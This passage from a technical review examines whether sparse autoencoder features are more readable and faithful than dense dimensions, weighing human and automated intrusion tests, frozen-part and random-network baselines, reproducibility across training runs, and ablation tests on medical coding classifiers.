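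These percentages come from only 59 dictionary summaries and 34 dense ones, because the language model summarized a feature only after finding its intruder. The 95% interval for the difference in acceptance is about −13 to 21 points for the first expert and −5 to 25 for the second, so neither difference is clear evidence that dictionary summaries are better.

The selection also hides much of the dictionary's advantage. The two experts accepted summaries for 49 and 54 of the 100 dictionary features, compared with 27 and 28 of the 100 dense dimensions. Each 100 includes features for which the language model never wrote a summary, so these figures are closer to what a user of the whole system would encounter.

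Acceptance also seems to be a lenient test. By the same calculation as before, about half of the 34 dense dimensions that passed the intrusion test did so by luck. Yet the experts accepted 27 or 28 of the 34 summaries, so they probably accepted at least ten for dimensions whose theme the language model had not recognized.

### A smaller advantage with AutoCodeDL

The AutoCodeDL study used the same kind of medical language model and a wider range of baselines. Wu and colleagues trained one autoencoder with an L1 penalty and another with SPINE's losses. The experts found 49% of the intruders for the L1 autoencoder and 56% for the SPINE one, compared with 45% for the original embedding dimensions. With 100 items per method, the differences of 4 and 11 points each have a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could explain either.

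AutoCodeDL's scores for dense dimensions are almost the same as DILA's, but its scores for sparse features are much lower. Two differences between the studies might explain this. In AutoCodeDL, the experts saw the text around each token, which can mention other medical conditions and distract from what the tokens have in common. DILA kept training its dictionary together with the classifier, which could have made the features more medical. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

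The experts scored 44% on random directions in the embedding space, almost the same as on its actual dimensions. A random direction has no learned meaning, but the tokens furthest along it may still resemble one another because similar tokens have similar embeddings. Some of the easiest items in the test repeated the same token. A score above 20% therefore doesn't show that training gave a dimension a meaning of its own.

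The experts did no better with two older ways of choosing directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose values are as independent of each other as possible. The experts scored 41% with PCA and 45% with ICA, although they judged only 40 items for ICA. So choosing new axes alone did not make the embedding more readable.

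### Neurons in image classifiers

Colin and colleagues ran the largest human comparison, recruiting 481 people online for three experiments. They kept the answers of the 392 who passed the practice round and attention checks and finished in a reasonable time. Each person saw only neurons or only dictionary elements, so nobody could work out the difference between the two and adjust their answers.

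The study covered 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and matched every neuron with one dictionary element. To find the match, Colin and colleagues did the following:

1. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most.
2. They collected the activity of the neuron's whole layer on those images.
3. They used non-negative matrix factorization to learn ten directions from this activity.
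4. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

Unlike a large sparse autoencoder, which has thousands of elements, this dictionary has ten, and it describes only the images that activate one neuron. The result shows that a learned direction can be clearer than the neuron it came from, but this may not hold for a typical feature in an overcomplete dictionary. Colin and colleagues recommend testing dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activity.

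People did better with the dictionary elements in all three experiments. On ResNet-50, the advantage was 4.7 points in the first experiment and 8.9 in the second, which tried to match the kinds of objects in the strong and weak examples. On VGG16, with the same control, it was 4.4 points. The margins of error are about 2 points, but they reflect differences between participants, and a new sample of 80 neurons could shift the result by more than that.

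Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier reported 83.0% for ResNet-50 neurons in nearly the same test, compared with 78.8% in Colin and colleagues' first experiment. This gap is almost as large as the one between neurons and dictionary elements in that first experiment. The two studies used different participants and slightly different units, so comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

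Controlling for object categories widened the gap from 4.7 to 8.9 points, as one would expect if some people had been relying on the category when they couldn't interpret a neuron. The control only partly worked, so a stricter one might widen the gap further, though it could also make the dictionary elements harder to recognize.

### Deeper layers and different networks

Dictionary elements from deeper layers were easier to recognize. Their scores correlated with depth at 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a dictionary grows with depth.

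This would be useful for explaining classifiers, since the last layers are closest to the decision. But a significant correlation for one group and a non-significant one for the other doesn't prove that the two correlations differ. A rough direct comparison, which treats the groups as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for ResNet-50 and 0.34 for VGG16. The trend is in the same direction in both networks, but the evidence that the gap grows is weaker than the evidence that it exists.

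Testing only neurons would have missed a difference between the networks. With neurons, people did about equally well on ResNet-50 and VGG16, at 76.2% and 77.1%, but with dictionary elements they did better on ResNet-50, at 85.1% against 81.5%.

Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition than VGG16. They measured how closely each dictionary direction follows a single neuron, on a scale from 0 (it involves all neurons equally) to 1 (it involves only one). The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. More of the patterns in ResNet-50 seem to be spread over several neurons, which would make its neurons look less readable than the information they carry. But the comparison covers only two networks, and many other differences between them could be responsible.

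People have also judged features from large sparse autoencoders for images, but without comparing them with dense dimensions. Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), trained dictionaries of up to 7,680 features on six image models. They showed 228 participants examples of a feature and asked them to click where it appeared in a new image. Average scores ranged from 71% for DINOv2 to 86% for a model trained on labelled images, with chance at 50%.

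These scores show that people can often locate features from a real sparse autoencoder. The features tested were those that mattered most for a prediction, which are the kind a user would want to read. Without the same test on neurons, we can't tell how much of this readability comes from the dictionary. Scores also varied by 15 points between models, so comparing a sparse dictionary from one network with dense dimensions from another could mislead.

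### What language models add

Language models can evaluate far more features than people can, so researchers have used them to compare dictionaries with several baselines at once. An early example is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). It scored features by simulation, in which GPT-3.5 predicted a feature's activity from GPT-4's description. Each method's score is the average correlation between predicted and actual activity over 150 features.

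In the early layers of a small language model, Pythia-70M, the dictionary features scored well above the original dimensions, random directions, PCA and ICA. This advantage shrank in later layers. The dictionary was about level with ICA by layer 4 and had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives in the final layer. The result didn't depend on including strongly activating texts. With randomly chosen texts alone, all the scores were lower, but the dictionary still did best, especially in the early layers.

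This trend is the opposite of the one in Colin and colleagues' image classifiers, where dictionary elements became easier to recognize with depth. The two studies used different networks, dictionaries and tasks. Colin and colleagues' participants only had to recognize a pattern, whereas a language model had to put the Pythia-70M patterns into words. Later features may be more complicated, or easier to describe by their effect on the next word. The fading advantage in Pythia-70M could therefore reflect poorer descriptions as well as less readable features.

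Scores also vary widely around the average. The first five features in one of the dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description of the worst, "actions performed by a subject or object", would fit a large part of any text. A dictionary can therefore score much better on average than its dense baseline and still contain many features that nobody can explain.

Bricken and colleagues found that the language model Claude also predicted the activity of features better than the activity of neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge which next words a feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions came only from the inputs, so this is some evidence that the features' meanings also apply to their effects.

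In the later AutoCodeDL study of medical classifiers, a language model found the intruder for 46% of the L1 features and 44% of the SPINE features. It scored 39% on the original dimensions and on random directions, 37% on ICA and 29% on PCA. The L1 features' 7-point advantage over the original dimensions is probably real, since the margin of error is about 4 points, but it is much smaller than the advantage in DILA.

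In DILA, the language model scored 59% on the same 100 sparse features and 34% on the same 100 dense dimensions that the experts judged. This 25-point gap lies between the experts' gaps of 24 and 27 points, although the model scored about 8 to 10 points lower than the experts on both features and dimensions. In one item, it picked "massive blood loss" as the intruder because it failed to connect this with banding, a procedure that can stop bleeding. Such mistakes make fewer features appear readable, but here they hardly changed the comparison between features and dimensions.

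### Which dense dimensions make a fair comparison?

"Dense dimensions" means several different things in these studies. In DILA, the dense dimensions are those of $Z$, the nonlinear layer inside ordinary label attention, while the autoencoder decomposes the language model's output embedding. This baseline makes sense for comparing the two attention mechanisms, since the dictionary replaces $Z$, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting a particular embedding in sparse form.

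AutoCodeDL compared an embedding's own dimensions with a dictionary for the same embedding, a closer comparison than DILA's, and found a smaller advantage for the dictionary. But experts' scores on the dense dimensions were similar in the two studies, while their scores on the dictionary features were higher in DILA, so the choice of baseline can't account for most of the difference.

Sparse features may have the largest advantage where the dense axes are arbitrary, but the evidence is mixed. In both AutoCodeDL and Pythia-70M, the original dimensions of the language-model embeddings were no more readable than random directions, which fits the argument that nothing ties concepts to those axes. Neurons that follow a nonlinear function are more likely to be meaningful, and Colin and colleagues' participants could recognize many of them without a dictionary. The small gap in their study and the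 large gap for GloVe both fit this pattern. Bricken and colleagues' results do not, because most of their neurons received the lowest grade even though those neurons also follow a nonlinear function.

Most of the tests also cover only one end of a dense dimension. Subramanian and colleagues took the words with the highest values, and the Pythia-70M study set negative values to zero. This simplifies the comparison, since most sparse features have no negative values, but a classifier can use both ends of a dense dimension, so anyone explaining its decisions has to understand the low values too. The corrected figure for AutoCodeDL's original dimensions was 31% readable. If each end independently had that chance of being readable, both ends would be readable for only about 10% of the dimensions. The tests may therefore make dense dimensions look easier to use than they are.

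A dense system can also have readable coordinates if people have already named its outputs. For each diagnosis code, Wu and colleagues took the tokens that label attention weighted most and tested them the same way as a feature's top tokens. The language model found the intruder for 58% of the codes, compared with 46% for the better of the two dictionaries. An automatic measure of similarity between the top four tokens gave the same ranking, with 0.41 for the codes, 0.30 for the L1 features and 0.24 for the original dimensions.

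For a user who only wants to know which words the classifier associates with a diagnosis, the existing attention weights were easier to read than either dictionary. They are therefore a more demanding standard of comparison than the original dimensions. But they aren't a direct alternative to a dictionary, because they were trained on labels from human coders, while the autoencoders learned their features without labels. A list of words for each diagnosis also can't reveal concepts that nobody has labelled.

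## Does the readability come from the learned dictionary or from sparsity itself?

People read sparse features more easily than dense dimensions, but this alone doesn't show why. The dictionary may have captured concepts that the network uses. Or a feature may look coherent only because it picks out a few similar inputs, which almost any selection rule will do if similar inputs have similar embeddings.

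Ranking embeddings by their inner product with a random direction can put related words together at the top of the list. Over all random directions, the inner products for two embeddings of equal length have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between them. If "dehiscence" lands 4 standard deviations above zero, high enough to top the list, a related word at a cosine of 0.9 will land at 3.6 on average, and an unrelated word at a cosine of 0 will average 0. The top of the list will therefore contain near neighbours, even though nobody learned the direction and the network may never use it. This is probably why the medical experts in the AutoCodeDL study scored well above chance on random directions.

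Sparsity could help readability by removing a feature's low values or by changing what the encoder learns. Setting a dense dimension's low values to zero leaves its top examples unchanged, so an intrusion test built from those examples would give the same score. Training under a sparsity limit does more, because the encoder has to learn when to activate each feature so that a few are enough to rebuild the embedding. Separating these effects from the effect of learned directions requires autoencoders in which some parts are not trained.

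### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every dictionary direction keeps its random starting value. The encoder still learns when to activate each feature.
- In the frozen encoder, the random starting weights determine what each feature responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.
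- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on the same 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average scores over three runs were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing |
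|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Random guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing test swaps feature values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

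The automated interpretation scores, which come from a single run, were also close. Korznikov and colleagues summarize them as 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for full training. They found some soft-frozen and frozen-encoder features with descriptions such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". They conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

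The summary figures make the baselines look stronger than they are individually, because the probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No baseline matched full training on every measure, and with five features the best baseline was 5 points behind. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three layers in two language models. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per autoencoder, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal.

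Some of the ties in editing mean very little, because the score averages how well an edit changes the target attribute and how well it leaves the others alone. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for a fully trained one.

The frozen encoder is the closest test of whether selecting a few similar inputs is enough for readability, and it did much worse than the summary suggests. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretation score above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. So some features are readable by luck, but most of the readability in these experiments depends on training the encoder.

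The soft-frozen decoder came close to full training, at 0.88 for BatchTopK. Its directions are less random than they sound, though. If $r$ is the starting direction and $t$ is a concept direction perpendicular to it, then

$$d = 0.8r + 0.6t$$

satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any feature being able to match a given concept direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but that doesn't rule out partial alignment.

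They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which by the same reasoning reduces the possible alignment from 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so these two scores, at least, depend little on how far the directions can move. It would be useful to know whether interpretation scores also change little.

Korznikov and colleagues made a rougher comparison for images, between trained autoencoders for CLIP and ones with entirely random weights. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They judged the features by eye, so the result is only a hint that the problem extends beyond language models.

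### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial 100-dimensional embeddings from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active in each embedding. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, and counted a known direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

| Autoencoder | Recovered, all features equally frequent | Recovered, frequencies vary widely |
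|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all directions occurred equally often, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. When their frequencies varied, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71%, and almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. Reconstruction quality therefore did not indicate that most of the dictionary was wrong.

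A dictionary could miss a concept that appears in only a handful of medical notes and still reconstruct the notes' embeddings well on average, which matters for classifiers with rare classes.

The artificial problem may be harder than the real one in that its active directions interfere more with the inactive ones. If every active concept has strength 1, an inactive direction's inner product with the sum of the 20 active directions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions would then look stronger than a typical active one. The same calculation for random directions with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 features and an L0 of 160 gives about 5. But the artificial concepts occur independently, whereas real concepts often occur together, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

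TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained the necessary information. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to TopK's strict limit on active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. But on Gemma 2 2B, its frozen versions were competitive with the fully trained one, so the team doesn't think TopK's advantage carries over to real embeddings.

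### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Another way to remove learned concepts is to randomize the network itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To compare the trained models with versions whose weights were random, they had a language model describe 100 features per autoencoder and predict where each would be active.

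For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which agrees with an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, and scores fell almost to chance.

Features from a random network are probably readable because the network still gives the same word a similar embedding each time, so a dictionary can find a direction for that word. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

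Single-token features are also the easiest to describe, as a commenter pointed out in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result. The commenter added that all the sampled features shown for random networks were single-token features. Bricken and colleagues, quoted in the same discussion, found features for tokens such as "span" and "nature" in their random-weight control, but could make little sense of the features that responded to more than one token.

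Heap and colleagues offer a short argument for how structure survives random weights. If an input is a sparse combination of concepts, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The strengths in $z$ are the same, and only the directions have changed. A dictionary trained on $Wx$ could therefore find the concepts that were in the data, regardless of how the network uses them. They also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers make their inputs look sparser than they were, but did not determine which effect matters more.

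A feature for the word "wound" could therefore be readable and present in a classifier's embedding even if the classifier never learned it. This is less likely for concepts that aren't already obvious in the input. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. Wesp and colleagues also found that anatomy recognition was far poorer with a random-weight image network than with the trained one. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average interpretation score may miss any extra structure that dictionaries find in trained models.

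### Features that change between training runs

If a dictionary found the network's own concepts, training it again from a different random start should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but from different starting weights. They paired each feature with one in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

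Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared between runs for Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries and higher L0 values reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK. This seems at odds with the synthetic results, where TopK was best at finding the true directions, although those tests didn't include L1.

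Features found in more runs had higher interpretation scores on average, but some unshared features were also easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The most similar feature in the other run was about something else. Two analysts could train dictionaries on the same classifier and give a user two different, equally readable lists of concepts for one prediction.

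In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's work, but the models and dictionaries differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched features only by their decoder directions.

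Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. They were also active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still had a much larger effect on both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions.

They also found that the unstable directions from different runs lie in much the same subspace, so the dictionaries may represent the same information along different axes. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the true directions and the same directions turned by 60 degrees both reconstructed every embedding. The two sets span the same plane, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other, so a matching test would find no shared features. The turned set was also polysemantic,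 so a reproducible subspace is evidence that the embeddings have real structure, but not that a dictionary has found the right features.

Readability scores are a poor guide to whether features will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Interpretation scores showed no consistent trend, and in several settings they were higher with less data. Even two runs on identical data share only some of their features, so 29% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

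*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares trained dictionaries with random ones to determine how much similarity to expect by chance. The study found that, with limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

### Neurons as a sparse basis

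The network's own neurons may be a better starting point than the human comparisons suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked units by estimated influence on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values.

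About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, which is about the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier work had used the output of each neuron layer, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own values instead reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100, and a better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

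The first result fits the earlier argument that concepts are more likely to line up with neurons than with the dimensions of a mixed output. Comparing a dictionary with those dimensions can therefore exaggerate what the dictionary adds.

Arora and colleagues, however, showed sparsity in a different sense. They found that a task depends on few neurons, not that few neurons are active for any input, and they did not ask people to read those neurons. In a second task, about state capitals, they found 257 influential neurons for a question about Dallas and picked out 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions. Changing one neuron, described as responding to "is" in connection with state capitals, made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions. This is good evidence that some neurons are both readable and important, but it doesn't show how readable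 the other 234 were. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### When the most active features are the least clear

An average readability score weights every feature equally, although some contribute far more to an embedding than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 autoencoders and ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of an input's total feature activity. In dictionaries of thousands of features, the ten most frequently active ones accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity.

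A language model was given a feature's description and three texts, and asked to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. By this measure, the dominant features were slightly harder to read, though the difference was absent for Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders.

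The pattern was stronger for redundancy. Dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features whose decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7) as the average active feature. In one autoencoder, a feature for "the" was active 316 times and a feature for possessives such as "their" was active 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their decoder directions still had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to the embedding made the same next word more likely.

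Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for cases where the encoder divides one direction among several contexts, each of which looks like a clear, separate concept. The sparsity limit may produce these readable features directly, since splitting the direction keeps few features active at once. A person would correctly describe when each feature is active, but would be wrong to infer that the network represents separate concepts.

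### Are the tests too blunt?

One reply to the frozen baselines is that even a vague description can score well, which leaves interpretation scores too little room to show a difference. A drop from 0.90 to 0.87 also looks larger as a rise in error rate from 10% to 13%. Chanin's audit of SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* supports this reply. SAEBench scores varied more between repeated evaluations of the same autoencoder, and were worse at separating good autoencoders from bad ones, than researchers had assumed. Even the most reliable test, a form of sparse probing, separated variants of one type of autoencoder poorly.

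This reply weakens the case for dictionaries as well as the case against them, because if a test can't detect the damage done by freezing the decoder, a high score on it is poor evidence that the learned directions are right.

A second reply is that none of the baselines is completely random. The frozen decoder has a trained encoder and receives embeddings from a trained network, and the random networks process real text, which has its own regularities. The baselines' success may therefore show that useful structure is easy to find, not that the trained dictionaries find nothing. I think this reply is right but incomplete, because a person who wants to explain a classifier also needs to know which features come from its training and which come from the data.

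The human results also hold whichever explanation is correct, so sparse features still help a user who only wants a readable index to a collection of embeddings. The cause of the readability matters when someone treats the features as the concepts that the classifier itself uses.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of the human comparisons described earlier included an autoencoder with frozen parts. The same judges could take the same intrusion test on all of the following, without knowing which was which:

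| Units to compare with ordinary trained features | What it would mean if they were equally readable |
|---|---|
| Features from a frozen encoder | Selecting a few similar inputs is enough |
| Features from a frozen decoder | Learning when to activate is enough, and the directions matter little |
| Features from a dictionary for a randomly initialized network | The structure of the data is enough |
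| Neurons from the same layer, before any mixing | The dictionary adds no readability |

For the results to be informative, researchers should draw the units at random, match them for how often they are active, and include weak activations as well as strong ones. Intruders should be close to the feature's apparent meaning. For a feature about round shapes, an intruder could be a text that uses "round" in another sense. Single-token features need a separate analysis, since random networks produce them too. If training the network contributes to readability, the trained network's advantage should be largest for features that respond to many different words.

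The test would also need many more items than the tests with medical experts, which used about 100 per method. Detecting a rise from 65% to 75% correct with 80% probability takes about 330 separate items per type of unit, and a rise from 65% to 70% takes about 1,400. Detecting a gap like that between 0.87 and 0.90 would take even more.

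## Does a readable feature explain the prediction?

To understand a decision, a person needs to know which inputs activate each feature, how much each feature contributed to the score, and what else contributed. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier computes.

### What ablation can miss

Ablation means removing a feature and running the classifier again. A large drop in the predicted class's probability shows that the prediction depended on the feature. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another feature may have been enough to produce the same prediction.

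Suppose two features each add 4 to a class's score and the constant is −2. The score is 6, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.998. Removing either feature leaves a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Removing both leaves a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12. Anyone who ablated the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

Testing combinations would reveal this, but it takes far more computation. Wu and colleagues needed 62 minutes to explain one medical note with KernelSHAP, a standard method that estimates each input's contribution by testing many combinations of inputs. Computing DILA's attention weights for a note took 0.04 seconds.

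Ablation can also remove too little of a concept. In the earlier example of shrinkage, the L1 penalty reduced a feature's value from 2 to 1.8. Subtracting $1.8d_2$ from the embedding leaves $0.2d_2$, so a tenth of the concept can still affect the score.

### The target code and the other codes

To test AutoCodeDL, Wu and colleagues took the most probable diagnosis code for each note and ablated features of the tokens highlighted for that code. They divided the drop in the code's probability by the total absolute change in the probabilities of all other codes. A high ratio means the ablation lowers the target code's probability and has little effect on the others. For example, removing a "depression" feature should lower the probabilities of codes for depressive disorders without changing the probability of the code for wound infection.

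| What the ablation removes from highlighted tokens | Drop in target code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 dictionary features | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| SPINE dictionary features | 0.862 | 2.703 | 0.319 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| The whole token | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Original dimensions | 0.575 | 2.105 | 0.273 |
| Random directions | 0.845 | 387.9 | 0.002 |

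The dictionaries have the highest ratios, but the best ratio is only 3% higher than the one for removing the highlighted tokens altogether. The total effect on other codes is three times the effect on the target code, although it is spread over more than 3,600 codes. Wu and colleagues describe this effect as minimal.

The ratios may be so similar because each method removes most of what the token contributes. Ablating all of a token's active features is close to deleting the token, because only the decoder bias and the reconstruction error remain.

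The choice of tokens matters far more. When Wu and colleagues ablated features across all tokens instead of only the highlighted ones, the ratio fell to 0.005 for the L1 dictionary and 0.061 for SPINE. The test is therefore good evidence that label attention finds relevant tokens, but weak evidence that the features in those tokens explain the prediction.

Wu and colleagues also tried a sufficiency test, which checks whether the explanation alone preserves the prediction. They replaced token embeddings with a feature's direction multiplied by its value. The predicted probability fell by 0.143 with L1 features and 0.462 with SPINE features, but it rose by 0.029 with random embeddings. Since random embeddings did better than the features, passing this test can't be evidence of a good explanation.

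### What counts as explaining a stop word

AutoCodeDL's success rate for highlighted stop words was 91% with the L1 dictionary and 89% with SPINE. For each of 12,891 stop words, Wu and colleagues looked up the highly active features in AutoCodeDL's table of features and codes. They counted a success if the right code was among the top ten for any of those features.

A word with many active features has many chances to succeed. Wu and colleagues set the cutoff for "highly active" at the 96.5th percentile, which allows up to 215 of the 6,144 dictionary features but only about 27 of the 768 original dimensions. In a sparse code, all the active features usually pass this cutoff. If a stop word has 50 active features, their lists could contain up to 500 different codes, while the lists for the original dimensions could contain at most 270.

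The original dimensions succeeded for 61% of the stop words, principal components for 53% and random directions for 37%. Some of the dictionary's advantage may therefore come from longer lists. A fairer test would give every method the same number of codes.

The stop words also seem to come from the same notes used to build the table (8,000 notes according to the main text, 1,600 according to the appendix). If so, the right code may be in the table because the tested word was itself ablated to build it. Testing on new notes would show whether the table generalizes. Still, a user who sees only a highlighted "and" can't tell why the model made its prediction, and the table at least suggests what to check.

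### Readable features that switch on no code

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the classifier a note made only of padding tokens, which carry no content. They raised one feature at a time to 50 and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. Only 928 L1 features and 1,353 SPINE features raised any code's probability that much.

A language model had earlier found the intruder for 2,828 L1 features, so at least 1,900 of the features that passed this readability test did not switch on a single code. The number is still over 1,000 after allowing for lucky guesses in the test. Many of these features may have smaller effects, or matter only in combination with others in a real note.

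The features that switched on codes are not necessarily good explanations either. A value of 50 is artificially large, and random directions switched on 3,681 codes, as many as the SPINE features. Wu and colleagues found more convincing evidence for SPINE when they built a new table from these increases and repeated the stop-word test. The table gave the right code for 89% of the words with SPINE, 55% with L1 and 26% with random directions, so SPINE features tend to have related effects in an empty note and in real ones.

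### Why DILA's other codes never change

For every note, Wu and colleagues took the most probable code and set its weights in DILA's attention matrix to zero for all the features active in the note. The code's probability fell by 0.954 on average, and the probabilities of the other codes did not change. Removing the highlighted tokens instead lowered the code's probability by 0.953 but changed the other codes' probabilities by a total of 21.7. Wu and colleagues present the lack of change in the other codes as evidence that the explanation is extremely precise.

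The zero follows from the design. Each code has its own column in the matrix and, as in the label attention model of Vu and colleagues, its own classifier, so changing one column can't affect any other code.

An untrained matrix would produce the same zero. So would dense label attention if someone set one code's weights in its final attention matrix to zero. Removing a token affects other codes because all codes share it, so the comparison involves two very different kinds of change.

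The drop of 0.954 is also less informative than it looks, because setting all these weights to zero gives every token equal attention. Suppose one token in a 2,000-token note contributes 5 to a code's score and every other token contributes −5. Going from 90% attention on that one token to equal attention on all tokens lowers the score from 4 to about −5 and the probability from 0.98 to 0.007.

The prediction would collapse like this whether or not the features that directed the attention were readable. A more informative test would set only the few largest weights to zero and compare the result with that of removing the same number of other active features.

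### Can experts match features to codes?

Wu and colleagues also tested whether DILA's two medical experts could tell which codes a feature influences. The experts saw a feature's summary and examples and chose which of two sets of codes fitted it better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The correct set contained the five codes with the largest weights for that feature. The experts chose correctly for 73% and 69% of 100 features, compared with 65% and 60% when the test used the dimensions and weights of dense label attention.

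The experts clearly did better than chance with DILA, so people with medical training can make some sense of the matrix. DILA's advantage over the dense version is uncertain because the differences of 8 and 9 percentage points each have a margin of error of about 13 points.

After correcting for guessing, the experts knew the right codes for 46% and 38% of the DILA features. With the same correction, the scores in the intrusion test were 59% and 61%. The features in the matching test also came with summaries, which the language model wrote only for features it could identify, so they were probably more readable than average. The tests differ in other ways, but the results suggest that recognizing a feature is easier than knowing how it affects the prediction.

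The experts got some answers wrong because they relied on medical knowledge and the matrix contained odd associations. One readable feature, about gallstones and stents, had its largest weights on codes for stitching cuts in various organs. Another, about tobacco use, pointed to lymphoma when the expert considered stomach ulcers more likely.

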